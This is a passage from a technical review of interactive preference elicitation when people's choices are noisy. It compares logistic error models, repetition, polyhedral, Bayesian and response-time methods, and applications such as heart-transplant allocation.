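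When a decision-maker finds two options almost equally good, it takes many repeated queries to establish which one they prefer. The decision-maker in the example prefers a sure 75 to a 76% chance of 100, but takes the sure 75 only 55% of the time. An analyst would need to repeat the query about 380 times before a 55 to 45 split differed from an even one at the usual 95% level. Even then, in about half of all attempts, the observed split would by chance be too narrow to reach that level. Detecting the preference 80% of the time takes about 780 repetitions.

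The logistic model requires so many more queries because errors become more common near ties. If people gave a wrong answer 20% of the time to every query, however close, each answer would carry at most 0.28 bits of information instead of 1. The analyst would need about 3.6 times as many queries as with error-free answers, but the number would still grow only like log(1/ε). Several of the repairs below assume such a constant error rate. In Spicer and colleagues' first experiment, close calls produced more contradictions, which suggests that a constant rate is too optimistic for them.

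### Repairs and what they assume

Most repairs keep the interactive queries but allow that any answer may be wrong. The next table applies several of them to the interview above, in which the decision-maker answered the first query incorrectly and the next three correctly.

| Assumption about errors | Conclusion about u(75) | Is 0.8 still possible? |
|---|---|---|
| No answer is wrong | 0.44 to 0.50 | no |
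| At most one of the four is wrong | 0.375 to 1 | yes |
| The chosen option is never worse by more than 0.1 | 0.34 to 0.60 | no |
| Each answer is wrong 20% of the time | 58% chance that it is above 0.5 | yes |
| Logistic errors with σ = 0.2 | best estimate 0.62, 95% range 0.2 to 1 | yes |

The simplest way to handle wrong answers is to repeat each query and take the majority answer, as Ge and colleagues do. This works for any utility function and any link function, as long as repeated answers are independent and more often right than wrong. But most of the repetition goes to near-ties. Asking each of the four bisection queries 15 times raises the chance that the final interval contains the true value from 14% to only 29%. If all 60 answers came from queries near the tie, a likelihood estimate would have a margin of about ±0.1. Repetition is more useful at the start of the interview, when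 mistakes do the most damage. Asking the first query three times instead of once raises the chance of a correct cut from 82% to 91%.

The next few repairs come from work on linear utilities, which are weighted sums of an option's attributes. Like Ge and colleagues' results, they could in principle apply to a curve of unknown shape once the breakpoints are fixed, but the studies don't test this.

*Ellipsoidal Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Sauré and Vielma, 2019) describes a method, proposed by Bertsimas and O'Hair in 2013, that allows for a limited number of wrong answers. The analyst keeps every set of weights that contradicts no more than a chosen fraction of the answers. The region these weights form is no longer a polyhedron, so finding its centre requires integer programming. The method doesn't need a probability model, but the analyst has to know a limit on the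 share of mistakes. This is awkward when the queries are chosen to be close calls, because with logistic noise people get nearly half of the closest ones wrong, and a limit near one half would exclude hardly any weights.

In their version of the polyhedral method, Toubia and colleagues instead assume that the respondent picks the better option with a fixed probability, which the analyst estimates from a pretest. Each choice then makes the weights on one side of the cut more probable without ruling out the other side. The result is a mixture of polyhedra, one for each subset of the answers that the analyst might trust. The number of polyhedra doubles with every question and reaches 65,536 after 16 questions, so the software concentrates on the most probable ones.

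Toubia and colleagues simulated respondents with logistic errors, which violates the error-free method's assumption, and asked each one eight questions. For the group with noisy answers and varied tastes, the error-free method's estimates had a typical error of 0.778, measured relative to the average size of a weight. Allowing for wrong answers when estimating the weights, while choosing questions the same way, reduced this to 0.648. Also allowing for them when choosing questions reduced it only to 0.645, so most of the benefit came from the estimation. This suggests a practical compromise, in which an analyst chooses questions with an error-free method and then fits a noise model to the answers.

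Pourkhajouei, Toffano and colleagues avoid probabilities during the interview by counting mistakes. They introduced the method in *An efficient non-Bayesian approach for interactive preference elicitation under noisy preference models* (2023), and *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models* (Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues, 2024) gives a longer account. The computer draws several thousand possible sets of weights at random and counts how many answers each one contradicts. It keeps the sets that contradict at most two more answers than the best-fitting set does, and stops when the same option is best under all of them. The analyst doesn't need to know the error rate, but the theory assumes it is the same for every query.

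In simulations with 1,000 options and 10% wrong answers, Escamocher and colleagues compared this method with a Bayesian one and with *minimax regret*. Minimax regret treats every answer as correct and recommends the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best. The table gives the average number of queries each method used and how often it found the best option.

| Attributes | Minimax regret | Chance of no wrong answers to it | Counting mistakes | Bayesian |
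|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% (5 queries) | 62% | 100% (11) | 97% (12) |
| 4 | 34% (8) | 44% | 100% (22) | 99% (18) |
| 5 | 34% (12) | 28% | 97% (30) | 97% (26) |
| 6 | 28% (17) | 17% | 100% (36) | 100% (36) |

The error-free method succeeded about as often as one would expect if a single wrong answer usually made it fail. The mistake-counting and Bayesian methods needed roughly two to three times as many queries. The mistake-counting method took about 0.04 seconds per query, against 3 to 6 seconds for the Bayesian method. However, the simulated error rate was constant, as the mistake-counting method assumes, and the test counts a recommendation as a failure even if it is nearly as good as the best option.

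*Probabilistic bisection* is the method closest to ordinary bisection. The analyst starts with a probability distribution for u(75), sets the lottery's chance of 100 at its median, and shifts probability towards the side that the answer points to. After a mistake, later answers can move the median back. Robertson, Zhang and Koyejo (2021) use a similar method in *Probabilistic Performance Metric Elicitation* to learn how an expert wants to score classification algorithms. They allow for general noise models and prove that the method converges. A constant error rate makes the updates simple. An analyst who believes the logistic model can use its probabilities instead, but convergence then slows to the 1/ε² rate.

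Sauré and Vielma use the logistic model. They start with a normal distribution for the weights and, after each answer, replace the exact updated distribution with a normal one that has the same mean and covariance. The plausible weights therefore always form an ellipsoid, and the update requires only one-dimensional integrals. A question's expected usefulness depends only on the expected utility gap between the options and the analyst's uncertainty about that gap. In simulations, the method estimated the weights more accurately than the other geometric methods, including the error-free polyhedral method. It assumes linear utilities, a known noise scale and a reasonable prior, although it was still more accurate than the others when the prior had the wrong mean.

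### An error margin and the heart-transplant study

The remaining fix assumes that people make mistakes only when two options are close in utility. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, assume that a person never chooses an option that is worse by more than a margin δ. The analyst then loosens the constraint from each answer by δ. If the assumption holds, the true weights always stay in the set of possible weights.

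The margin also limits accuracy, because a bisection with consistent answers can't narrow the range for u(75) below 2δ. Logistic errors can exceed any fixed margin. The decision-maker in the example gets the first bisection query wrong 18% of the time despite a gap of 0.3, and a margin of 0.1 would not keep the true value in the range after that error.

Zilberstein and colleagues studied how people weigh six outcomes of the US heart allocation system, such as years of life gained per donor heart, survival on the waiting list and transplant rates for disadvantaged patients. They assume linear utilities and first ask up to 30 questions using a method much like the polyhedral one. If the weights are still too uncertain, they ask people to rank some of the remaining candidate outcomes through pairwise comparisons and infer which others cannot be best.

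They prove that, with d attributes, any method needs at least on the order of d·log(1/ε) queries, even without errors. This is because Q queries with three possible answers (the third is "too close to call") can produce only 3^Q patterns of answers, while the number of weight vectors to tell apart grows like (1/ε)^(d−1). For six attributes and an ε of 0.05, this gives about 14 queries, ignoring constants. The guaranteed upper limit on the number of queries their algorithm needs is higher, on the order of d²·log²(1/ε), apart from a further logarithmic factor and the first 30 questions.

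They also show that finding the exact best option for two people with arbitrary increasing utilities can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of attributes, which is why they assume linearity. But the proof uses utilities that jump from 0 to 1, so it doesn't rule out approximate answers for smooth utilities. The exponential growth also isn't a problem when money is the only attribute.

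The main guarantees assume error-free answers. Noise can build up in the second phase because the algorithm combines many answers to infer comparisons that nobody made. Zilberstein and colleagues give a way to limit this buildup, but the bound on the number of queries is then no longer guaranteed. In simulations with a margin of up to 0.1, the error in the weights stayed below 0.35. That was 30% lower than for Ge and colleagues' search but could still be several times the target of 0.05.

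Twenty-six people completed the real questionnaire, in an average of 40 queries and at most 74. Each then answered ten new queries, and the fitted weights predicted 76% of these answers, or 80% excluding "too close to call" answers. Nearly 9% of the answers still disagreed with the fitted weights after allowing a margin of 0.1, which is hard to reconcile with error-free answers and weights known to within 0.05. Because the queries were new, the test can't distinguish wrong answers from preferences that aren't linear. For the 13 people who had given written explanations, large language models that also used those explanations predicted answers less accurately than the linear weights did. This only weakly supports linearity, since nobody fitted a more flexible utility function to the same answers.

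Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the weights and trained an allocation policy to maximize the resulting utility. In a simulation of April to December 2019, the policy achieved 95% of the utility possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current US policy. But a simple rule that gives each heart to the patient with the most years to gain achieved 92% without using the elicited weights. Moderate errors in the weights would therefore probably have made little difference to the trained policy's performance in this case.

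### A guaranteed range or an estimate

If every answer is correct and the assumptions about utility hold, the ambiguity set contains the true function, and an option that is best for every function in the set is guaranteed to be best for the decision-maker. One wrong answer can void this guarantee, and the set doesn't show how likely that is. A logistic estimate comes with a confidence statement instead, for example that 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true value. Wei and colleagues make a similar contrast between polyhedral methods and Bayesian ones, which converge in probability. The confidence statement depends on the noise model, and Zilberstein and colleagues point out that Bayesian results also depend on the prior.

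Error-free methods and the logistic model can give very different ranges for a utility even when every answer is correct. Four correct bisection answers place u(75) between 0.75 and 0.8125. With σ at 0.2, the logistic model estimates u(75) at 0.74 from the same answers, with a 95% range of about 0.29 to 1. Both approaches favour a sure 75 over a 70% chance of 100, but only the logistic model's range includes values below 0.7, which indicates that the analyst should ask more questions first.

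An ambiguity set is more useful when the answers are reliable and the main uncertainty is about payoffs that no query has covered. For example, it shows how uncertain u(60) remains when u(50) and u(75) are known, while a fitted curve with straight lines between breakpoints hides that uncertainty. Reliable answers are plausible when the options differ clearly and the decision-maker has time to reconsider. The worst-case rule also suits a single decision in which a bad choice would be disastrous. An estimate is better when many answers are close calls, when good average results matter more than the worst case, or when the analyst must decide whether more questions are worthwhile.

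An analyst can also combine the two approaches by keeping every utility function that explains the answers nearly as well as the best one. For a single unknown utility with σ known, a 95% range contains every value whose likelihood is at least about a seventh of the maximum. Applying the worst-case rule to such a set protects the decision-maker from both noise and gaps between breakpoints. One wrong answer can't permanently exclude the true function from the set, although the set isn't certain to contain it.

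### Direct comparisons

The evidence that noise models outperform error-free methods comes mostly from simulations with linear utilities, and even there the advantage isn't uniform. Toubia and colleagues simulated noisy respondents with similar tastes and analysed all the answers with the same Bayesian method. A fixed questionnaire gave more accurate estimates than either the error-free polyhedral questions or the version with a constant error rate.

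Toubia and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 2,255 wine consumers in the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Each person answered two sets of questions designed by different methods, then ranked six cases of wine for a chance to win one. Some people received the error-free polyhedral version and a fixed questionnaire, while the others received the constant-error polyhedral version and a questionnaire tailored to the average respondent. Toubia and colleagues report that the new methods "show promise", but no participant received both polyhedral versions.

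In *Eliciting consumer preferences using robust adaptive choice questionnaires*, Abernethy and colleagues (2008) used simulations and an online study of 500 people to test questionnaires designed to tolerate response error. These did better than existing questionnaires in most cases. This is the most direct evidence from real people that allowing for errors helps, but it concerns product preferences rather than utility curves of unknown shape.

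For such curves, no study appears to have tested an error-free method and a logistic one on the same people. Chen and Liu, Zhang and colleagues, and Wei and colleagues all used simulated decision-makers, and only Chen and Liu's made mistakes. A fair test would need two questionnaires per person, as in the wine experiment, because each method chooses its own queries. It would also need further choices that neither method had used, to check which estimated curve predicts better.

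## When the logistic noise model is wrong

Chen and Liu's method leaves the utility curve free but models the noise with a formula that has one parameter, σ. If that formula is wrong, it can distort the estimated utilities. An analyst can assume less about the noise, but can then learn less about utility from the answers.

### One unknown link function for every query

A weaker assumption than logistic noise is that the same increasing link function applies to every query. Economists call such noise *Fechnerian*, after the psychologist Gustav Fechner. The logistic and probit models are both examples.

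Equal choice frequencies then mean equal utility gaps, whatever the link function. If a flat beats the worst flat on the list as often as the best flat beats it, its utility is 0.5. The analyst can look for flats with utilities of 0.25 and 0.75 in the same way, and so on. Gérard Debreu proved in 1958 that choice probabilities determine utility up to the choice of zero and unit if two conditions hold. The set of options must contain such intermediate cases, and whenever A beats B as often as C beats D, A must also beat C as often as B beats D. An analyst can test the second condition.

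With a short list of options, much less is certain. For example, if four flats have utilities of 0, 0.3, 0.8 and 1, an analyst who knew the exact choice frequencies for all six pairs but not the link function could conclude only that the middle step in utility is the largest and the top step the smallest. The second flat's utility could be anything between 0 and 0.5, and the third's anything between 0.67 and 1, so any narrower estimate depends on assuming the logistic formula.

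Lotteries solve this problem if the errors are symmetric, because the analyst can adjust the stated probabilities until the decision-maker chooses each option half the time. The analyst then needs the noise formula only to interpret choice frequencies other than 50%. Chen and Liu note that other researchers have extended Matzkin's method to errors of unspecified distribution, although that work concerns sure outcomes.

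### Noise that differs from pair to pair

The link function may differ between queries. Some comparisons are harder than others, and the errors may be skewed. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) allows the noise in each pair to have any distribution with mean zero, and shows that choice frequencies then reveal nothing about preferences, not even which of two options is better.

For example, the decision-maker with the bill values a sure 50 at 0.3 and a 36% chance of 100 at 0.36, so the lottery is better by 0.06. Suppose the sure 50 seems better by 0.1 on 60% of occasions, and the lottery seems better by 0.3 on the other 40%. The lottery's average advantage is 0.4 × 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so the errors average zero. But the decision-maker chooses the sure 50 on 60% of occasions, and an analyst who trusts the majority would wrongly conclude that u(50) is above 0.36.

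If the noise in each pair is symmetric around the true difference in utility, the option chosen more often is always the better one. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues argue that symmetry isn't a safe assumption. In their example, a person whose attitude to risk varies between occasions chooses between a sure 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of 20. The person takes the sure amount 60% of the time, even though the lottery's utility is higher by 0.05 on average.

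That example depends on how one scales the utilities. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give a payoff of 1 a utility of 1 on every occasion. If a payoff of 20 has a utility of 1 instead, as is usual, the average favours the sure payment by about 0.05 and agrees with the majority. When someone's attitude to risk varies, "the better option on average" may not have a clear meaning. The general result still holds for a person with fixed utilities and lopsided errors.

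### What response times add

People usually take longer over close decisions. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use this to recover preferences without assuming a shape for the noise distribution. They assume that response time depends only on the size of the utility difference the person perceives on that occasion, errors included, and falls as that difference grows. The analyst doesn't need to know the exact relationship, but it must be the same whichever option the person chooses.

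A fast choice then means a large felt difference in favour of the chosen option. The test is whether the person chose A at least as often as B within every time limit. If so, felt differences above any given size favour A at least as often as B. The average felt difference therefore can't favour B, and because the errors average zero, the true difference can't either.

Suppose two people each choose between a sure 50 and a lottery 100 times:

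| Answers given within | First person: sure 50 | First person: lottery | Second person: sure 50 | Second person: lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 15 | 8 | 5 | 25 |
| 4 seconds | 40 | 22 | 30 | 38 |
| any time | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

Both people choose the sure 50 in 60% of trials. For the first person, the sure 50 is chosen more often than the lottery among the choices made within any given time limit, so it is at least as good as the lottery. The second person chooses the lottery less often but much faster, the pattern that lopsided errors produce. The test is inconclusive for this person, so the analyst avoids possibly misjudging their preference.

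Any model with symmetric noise, including the logistic model, produces data that pass the test if its response times follow this rule. For an analyst who believes the errors are logistic, the test's only drawback is therefore that it requires extra answers to estimate the distribution of response times.

If the noise is symmetric, response times can also rank two options that the person has never compared. Suppose A and B each usually beat a reference option R. Half of all felt differences between A and R are larger than the true one. So if the person picks A over R with probability p, the true difference corresponds to the 1/(2p) quantile of response times among the choices of A. For p = 0.8, this is the 62.5th percentile. The analyst finds the corresponding time for B in the same way, and the option with the shorter time is better.

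Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, tested this rule on two existing lottery experiments. In one, 60 people chose from each of 20 pairs 12 times under each of four conditions. In the other, 30 people chose from each of 10 pairs 20 times. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani used only the comparisons with one reference lottery to predict the remaining choices. The rule predicted 76% of them correctly in the first experiment and 72% in the second. Four parametric models, which combined exponential or power utilities with random errors in either the utilities or the attitude to risk, predicted between 51% and 60% correctly. In an earlier application to choices between snacks, the rule predicted 81% correctly.

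These results are good evidence against the parametric models, but not specifically against logistic noise. The response-time method can rank the lotteries in any order, while each rival describes attitude to risk with a single parameter. The comparison didn't include a model with a free utility curve and logistic errors, which would have separated the effect of restricting the utility function from the effect of assuming logistic noise.

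The response-time method's advantage also disappeared when Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani assumed Fechnerian noise to predict exact choice frequencies. Its predictions were off by 21 percentage points on average in the first experiment and 26 in the second. The best parametric model, a different one in each experiment, was off by 14 and 19.

The method needs accurate timing and many repetitions of each query. It can also fail if something besides the felt difference affects speed, such as an impulse to choose the safe option.

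### How the wrong noise changes the estimates

The running example shows roughly how much these problems matter. The analyst asks the same three queries as before: a sure 50 or a 50% chance of 100, a sure 75 or a 50% chance of 100, and a sure 75 or a 90% chance of 100. The table shows what the logistic model would estimate from the expected frequencies if a different process produced the answers.

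| How the answers really arise | u(50) | u(75) | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic errors with σ = 0.2, as assumed | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| The same, but one answer in ten is a coin flip | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| The same, but the third query is twice as noisy | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.23 |
| The same, plus as many queries offering 100 or 75, always answered correctly | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| The decision-maker also distorts probabilities | 0.33 | 1.02 | 0.27 |
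| The bill is due only half the time | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.20 |

Careless answers do little harm if they are spread evenly over all the queries, because a larger σ absorbs them. Noise that differs between queries is worse, because the analyst mistakes part of the difference in noise for a difference in utility. In every row except the fourth, the logistic model fits the three frequencies perfectly, so the analyst cannot detect the error from the fit.

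The fourth row shows the effect of queries with an obvious answer. The model predicts that the decision-maker takes 50 over 75 about 8% of the time and 75 over 100 about 27% of the time, but real people rarely make such mistakes with cash. An analyst who includes these answers in the fit treats the rarity of mistakes as evidence that the step from 75 to 100 is large. The estimate of u(75) falls to 0.73, and the analyst would wrongly recommend a 77% chance of 100 over a sure 75. Obvious queries are useful for checking that someone is paying attention, but the analyst should leave them out of the fit.

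Complicated lotteries can cause the problem in the third row. According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, Buschena and Zilberman found in 2000 that their data favoured alternatives to expected utility if they assumed equal noise in every query. None of those alternatives improved on expected utility once the noise was allowed to vary between queries.

If the analyst knows how much noisier some queries are than others, they can divide each query's utility difference by its relative noise scale, and the estimation problem stays convex. Otherwise they have to estimate the scales too, which generally makes the problem non-convex and requires many more answers.

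### When greater caution predicts more risk-taking

Adding errors to utilities can also have a strange effect on predictions about cautious people. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, consider a choice between a sure $5 and a gamble that pays $60 with probability 10% and $1 otherwise. They use the power utility x^(1−ω)/(1−ω), where a higher ω means greater risk aversion. People with an ω below 0.19 prefer the gamble, and everyone else prefers the $5. With logistic errors and σ fixed at 1, the probabilities are:

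| Risk aversion ω | 0 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of taking the gamble | 87% | about 50% | 22% | 33% | 44% |

Once ω exceeds 0.75, the model implies that more risk-averse people are more likely to gamble. As ω rises, the utilities of all these payoffs get closer together while the errors stay the same size, so the choice approaches a coin flip. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that this happens for every pair in which one gamble is riskier than the other, with either power or exponential utilities and any independent, identically distributed errors.

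The same choice frequency can therefore fit two very different attitudes to risk. A *random parameter model*, in which ω itself varies from one choice to the next, doesn't have this anomaly, because a higher typical ω always makes the riskier option less likely. In data from 253 people, the usual model estimated ω at 0.66 and a random parameter model estimated it at 0.75. For the most risk-averse participants, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87 respectively.

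Setting the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1, as Chen and Liu do, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. For example, suppose people have exponential utilities over payoffs from 0 to 100, σ is 0.2, and the choice is between a sure 50 and a coin toss for 25 or 75. A risk-neutral person takes the toss 50% of the time and a moderately risk-averse person 41% of the time. An extremely risk-averse person takes it more often, 47% of the time, because 25 is already nearly as good as 100 for them, so 25, 50 and 75 have almost the same utility.

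This matters less for an analyst who estimates the utility curve without assuming its form. With enough different queries, the choice frequencies determine each utility, so two attitudes to risk can't fit equally well. But the odd prediction remains, and if people's attitudes to risk vary from moment to moment, the estimated curve will be biased.

### Distorted probabilities and changing preferences

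Some apparent noise is systematic bias. In the fifth row of the earlier table, the decision-maker has the usual utilities and logistic errors but weights probabilities by Tversky and Kahneman's formula, which treats a 50% chance as 42% and a 90% chance as 71%. Lotteries therefore look worse than they should, and the decision-maker takes the sure payments more often. The analyst attributes this to utility and concludes that 75 is worth slightly more than 100. Requiring utility to increase with the amount would lower the estimated utility of 75 to 1 and hide this warning sign.

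Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe's 1996 trade-off method can avoid this bias by comparing pairs of lotteries with the same probabilities. Suppose the decision-maker is indifferent between a coin toss for 60 or 10 and one for 50 or 20, and also between a toss for 72 or 10 and one for 60 or 20. The gains from 50 to 60 and from 60 to 72 each offset the same loss, from 20 to 10, so they must be equally valuable, however the decision-maker weights a 50% chance.

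Preferences can also change with circumstances. Chen and Liu call this the other common source of inconsistent choices but do not model it. In the last row of the table, the decision-maker has a bill to pay on half of the days and is risk-neutral on the others. The estimated utilities, 0.41 and 0.78, are close to the average of the two sets and match neither. On a day when the bill is due, the analyst would wrongly recommend a sure 50 over a 40% chance of 100. The estimated σ is still 0.20, so the analyst cannot tell from it that the answers come from two different utility functions.

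Some preferences do not fit any ranking. Alos Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) used response times and choice frequencies to separate errors from cyclic preferences. In two datasets, a substantial proportion of transitivity violations reflected real preferences. No model with a single utility function and random errors can account for those violations, whatever the distribution of the errors.

### Conflicting values within one person

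The logistic model gives the same choice probabilities to any two comparisons with the same utility gap. The gap between two nearly identical flats can equal the gap between a large flat far from work and a tiny one next door to work. But the second choice may feel much harder, and people may make it differently.

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model this for people who say how an automated system should make decisions, such as who should receive a donated kidney. Each person has several priorities with different weights. The model adds up the weighted evidence for each option separately:

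- If the total evidence for both options is below a threshold, the person is indifferent.
- If there is enough evidence, but the difference between the two sides is small compared with the total, the person is conflicted.
- Otherwise the person has a clear preference.

This model is the ordinary logistic model when both thresholds are zero and the link function is logistic. There is some evidence that people feel such conflict. Flanigan and Si examined interviews in which 20 people each talked through three kidney-allocation choices. They found that 18 of the 20 showed signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or saying the choice was hard.

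Flanigan and Si simulated people whose priorities were weights on five features of potential recipients. A learning algorithm selected its own queries and estimated the weights using a logistic model of errors. When the simulated people were undecided but had to choose, they followed one of three rules: toss a coin, go by their most important priority that favoured either option, or choose the recipient most similar to themselves. The researchers repeated each test with 40 sets of weights.

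| How people resolve indecision | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.5% | 21% |
| Most important priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Similarity to themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

Each loss is the share of the available utility that is missed when decisions are based on the estimated weights. The errors in the weights were 14–24% of the largest possible error. A wrong noise model therefore did little harm to typical decisions, but it matters if the analyst wants to know what the person values or has to avoid a single very bad decision.

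Letting people report that they were undecided greatly reduced the error in the weights. With both thresholds at 0.4, the total error, which can be at most 2, fell below 0.05 after about 25 queries. When people were forced to choose, it was still 0.16 after 100 queries, even though they answered exactly as the logistic model assumes. Discarding the undecided answers gave a larger error of 0.34. Having people distinguish conflict from indifference made almost no difference.

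In one variant, the algorithm had to estimate the thresholds, and it learned the weights almost as fast as when it knew them. In a second variant, it replaced the logistic curve with a flexible mixture of normal distributions. This slowed learning from forced choices but hardly slowed it when people could report indecision. The true noise was logistic in both variants, so the second shows how much learning slows when the noise distribution is unknown, rather than what happens when the algorithm assumes the wrong one.

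All of this assumes that people report indecision accurately, and Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might report it to avoid thinking. They also model utility as a weighted sum of known features, whereas with a single amount of money there is less to be conflicted about.

Flanigan and Si also describe values that comparisons can miss entirely. Suppose someone wants two identical goods shared equally between two people. If asked who should get the first good, they can't answer without knowing who gets the second. In Flanigan and Si's model, the priority on equality then favours neither person, so it doesn't affect the answers, and no link function can recover its weight.

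### Robustness tests and correlated errors

Few studies have deliberately fitted a logistic model to answers with a different kind of noise. Canal, Massimino and colleagues' *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons* represents each food as a point in a multidimensional space and assumes that a user prefers foods close to an ideal point. Its algorithms assume logistic errors and look for this point with 40 well-chosen queries. The new algorithms estimated the ideal point better than earlier methods, both when the simulated answers had logistic errors and when they had normal errors.

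This is reassuring but not a demanding test, since the normal and logistic curves are nearly identical. Also, one test used a four-dimensional space and the other a seven-dimensional one, so comparing them doesn't show how much the wrong assumption reduced accuracy.

Correlated errors are a more serious departure from the logistic model, which assumes that each option's error is independent. Similar options probably share some of their errors. If a distracted decision-maker undervalues money for a moment, both 50 and 75 seem worse, but 75 still seems better. Shared errors cancel out when the two options are compared, which may be one reason people so rarely choose the smaller sum.

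Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove that pairwise choices aren't enough to identify correlations between options' errors when the errors are normal. In the simplest case, three options have the same average utility, and each beats any other half the time, whatever the correlations. When the averages differ, infinitely many combinations of utilities and correlations still produce the same pairwise frequencies. If A beats B 73% of the time, the gap in average utility might be large with independent errors, or small with nearly identical errors.

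Asking people to pick the best of three options solves this in principle, because those choices determine both the average utilities and the correlations. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues give an efficient method for estimating them. However, the number of answers in their guarantee grows with the 24th power of 1/γ, where γ is a lower limit on the probability of every possible ranking of three options. Since γ can't exceed one sixth, this factor is at least 10¹⁸, so an analyst can't use the guarantee to decide how many answers to collect.

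### Reasons to use the logistic model anyway, and ways to check it

Logistic and normal errors both keep the estimation problem convex, which is a reason to prefer either to a more flexible noise model. Chen and Liu also defend Gumbel errors as an approximation to normal ones. An analyst with a few dozen answers can't estimate both the utilities and the shape of the noise, and in the table for the running example, moderate carelessness seems to do little damage. The logistic model is most trustworthy when the queries are similar in form and difficulty and many are near-ties.

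The analyst can test the logistic noise model by asking more kinds of query than there are unknowns, repeating each one, and comparing the observed frequencies with the fitted ones. For sure outcomes, one such test is to check whether odds multiply along a chain. Spreading the repetitions over several days helps detect changing preferences. In the example, the decision-maker prefers a sure 50 to a 50% chance of 100 in 27% of answers when the bill is due and in 50% when it isn't. About 70 answers on each kind of day would probably reveal the difference.

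Distorted probabilities are easiest to detect with queries that would be redundant if the person did not distort them. One example is the choice between a 50% chance of 50 and a 15% chance of 100, which is the choice between a sure 50 and a 30% chance of 100 with both probabilities halved. Someone who distorts probabilities as in the fifth row of the table would take the first lottery only 38% of the time, while the fitted model predicts 52%. About 100 repetitions would usually be enough to detect the difference.

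Other failures are much harder to detect. If the third query is twice as noisy as the others, the fitted model predicts that the decision-maker will choose a sure 50 over a 30% chance of 100 in 47% of trials, when the true figure is 50%. Detecting that difference would take about 2,000 repetitions. In such cases the analyst can only refit the model to the answers under different assumptions, such as more noise in the complicated queries, and see whether the recommendation changes.
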